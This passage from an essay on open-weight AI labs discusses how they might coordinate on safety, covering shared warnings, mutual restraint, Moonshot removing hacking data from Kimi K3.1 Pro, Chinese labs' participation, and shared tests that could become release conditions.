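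Secrecy puts labs outside the forum at risk. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used open models to create jailbreaks that also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Models from different companies can evidently share flaws, so a warning kept within the forum may leave Mistral or Moonshot exposed to the same attack. The labs left out are often the ones that can't correct a model after release.

### Why restraint is harder

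Mutual restraint means that several labs agree not to train or release something. Suppose two labs could each leave hacking skill out of their next model, and we measure the effect on one lab's yearly sales in millions of dollars.

| | Rival leaves the skill out | Rival keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Lab leaves the skill out | −5 | −20 |
| Lab keeps it | +15 | 0 |

The lab earns $20 million more by keeping the skill, whatever the rival does. The public might be much safer if both left it out, but neither lab would make money from that benefit. Sharing code is different because a firm that contributes can save itself money.

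Restraint also fails more easily than shared funding when one firm stays out. Software still gets nine-tenths of the security repairs if nine of ten companies pay for them, but if nine of ten open-weight labs leave hacking skill out of their models, attackers download the tenth lab's model. Varian's economic model includes a similar case, in which everyone gets only as much protection as the weakest participant provides, and the participant with the least to gain relative to its costs determines that level.

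Foundations have few rules that could stop members from releasing unsafe models. Meta, for example, can belong to the PyTorch Foundation and still release any model it likes. Competition law also limits what members could agree to, since regulators are suspicious of rivals that agree to withhold products.

The nearest thing to a mutual agreement came from a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to set limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or release a model they couldn't keep within those limits. But each company chose its own limits and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them.

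### Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material

A lab can also act alone. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that the removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The weights became public on 4 November.

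The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But its predecessor had failed 67 per cent of the tasks, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement between the two versions, and an attacker would still much prefer the new model. Hacking probably draws heavily on general programming ability, which a lab can't filter out without ruining the product, whereas making a biological weapon depends more on specialised knowledge that a filter can find.

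Moonshot doesn't seem to have lost its position by taking this step. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that on 3 December the model ranked first among open-weight models on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The table above may therefore overstate how much a lab loses by removing only a narrow skill. One case can't settle that, and Moonshot might have had more customers without the removal.

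One can also argue that Moonshot made the wrong choice, because defenders use hacking skill to test their own systems and understand attacks. Hugging Face needed a capable open model when closed ones refused to help. The Open Secure AI Alliance would presumably want open models to be good at security work, but many of the same abilities help attackers. Open-weight labs would have to settle this disagreement before agreeing on a common limit. They could more easily agree to run the same hacking test before every release and publish the score, which would at least show which labs had held back.

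### Chinese labs in shared projects

An agreement among open-weight labs would achieve little without Chinese labs, which make many of the best open models. Chinese companies already take part in American foundations. Huawei has a seat on the Linux Foundation's board. Huawei and Alibaba are both gold members of the Agentic AI Foundation, and Alibaba has donated a project to it. According to the foundation, Ant Group, which publishes the Ling family of open-weight models, became a gold member in October.

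The main Chinese open-weight labs are much less visible in joint safety work. None of them is on the Open Secure AI Alliance's list, and the Frontier Model Forum's first six members were all American. In its launch statement, Nvidia described AI security as a choice facing "the United States and its partners", which did not encourage Chinese labs to join. Export controls also matter, because they generally don't apply to published code but may apply to a confidential exchange with a restricted company such as Huawei.

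Labs on either side of this divide can use each other's tools without joining any organization. Moonshot can download Shieldstral, and Mistral can use Qwen3Guard. Private warnings need trust and a legal agreement, so they are much less likely to reach labs on both sides.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments through a Chinese industry association. The commitments resemble Western ones in content and also rely on companies to comply voluntarily.

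### How a shared test can become a condition

A foundation that can't order a lab to hold back may still write the test that a customer or government later requires. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation has done this with Kubernetes since 2017. It owns the Kubernetes name, and a vendor may call its product certified Kubernetes only if it passes a common set of tests. Vendors accept this limited control over their products because customers look for the name.

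AILuminate could work in a similar way. If hospitals bought only models graded "Very Good", every lab that wanted their business would have to earn that grade, whether or not it belonged to MLCommons. A lab that spent money on safety would no longer lose those customers to a cheaper, less careful rival.

Regulators have an even stronger position. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, even if they publish the weights. A test that rivals have already agreed on would be an obvious candidate. Similarly, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to keep a machine-readable list of their software's components, and SPDX, a common format for such lists, is a Linux Foundation project.

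This reply to the problem of restraint is fairly convincing for companies that sell or host models. It is weaker for a person who downloads a model for free, since that person has no contract to lose. Labs also have a motive to write tests that their own models will pass, so outsiders need real influence over how the tests are designed.

Most existing safety tests examine a model in its original state, but a useful test for open weights has to allow for tampering. OpenAI ran such a test before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as they could at biology and hacking, tested it, and concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. MLCommons or a similar body could turn that procedure into a standard test with a fixed budget for tampering. A buyer or regulator could then require the result before the weights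 are published, when the lab can still change them or keep them private.
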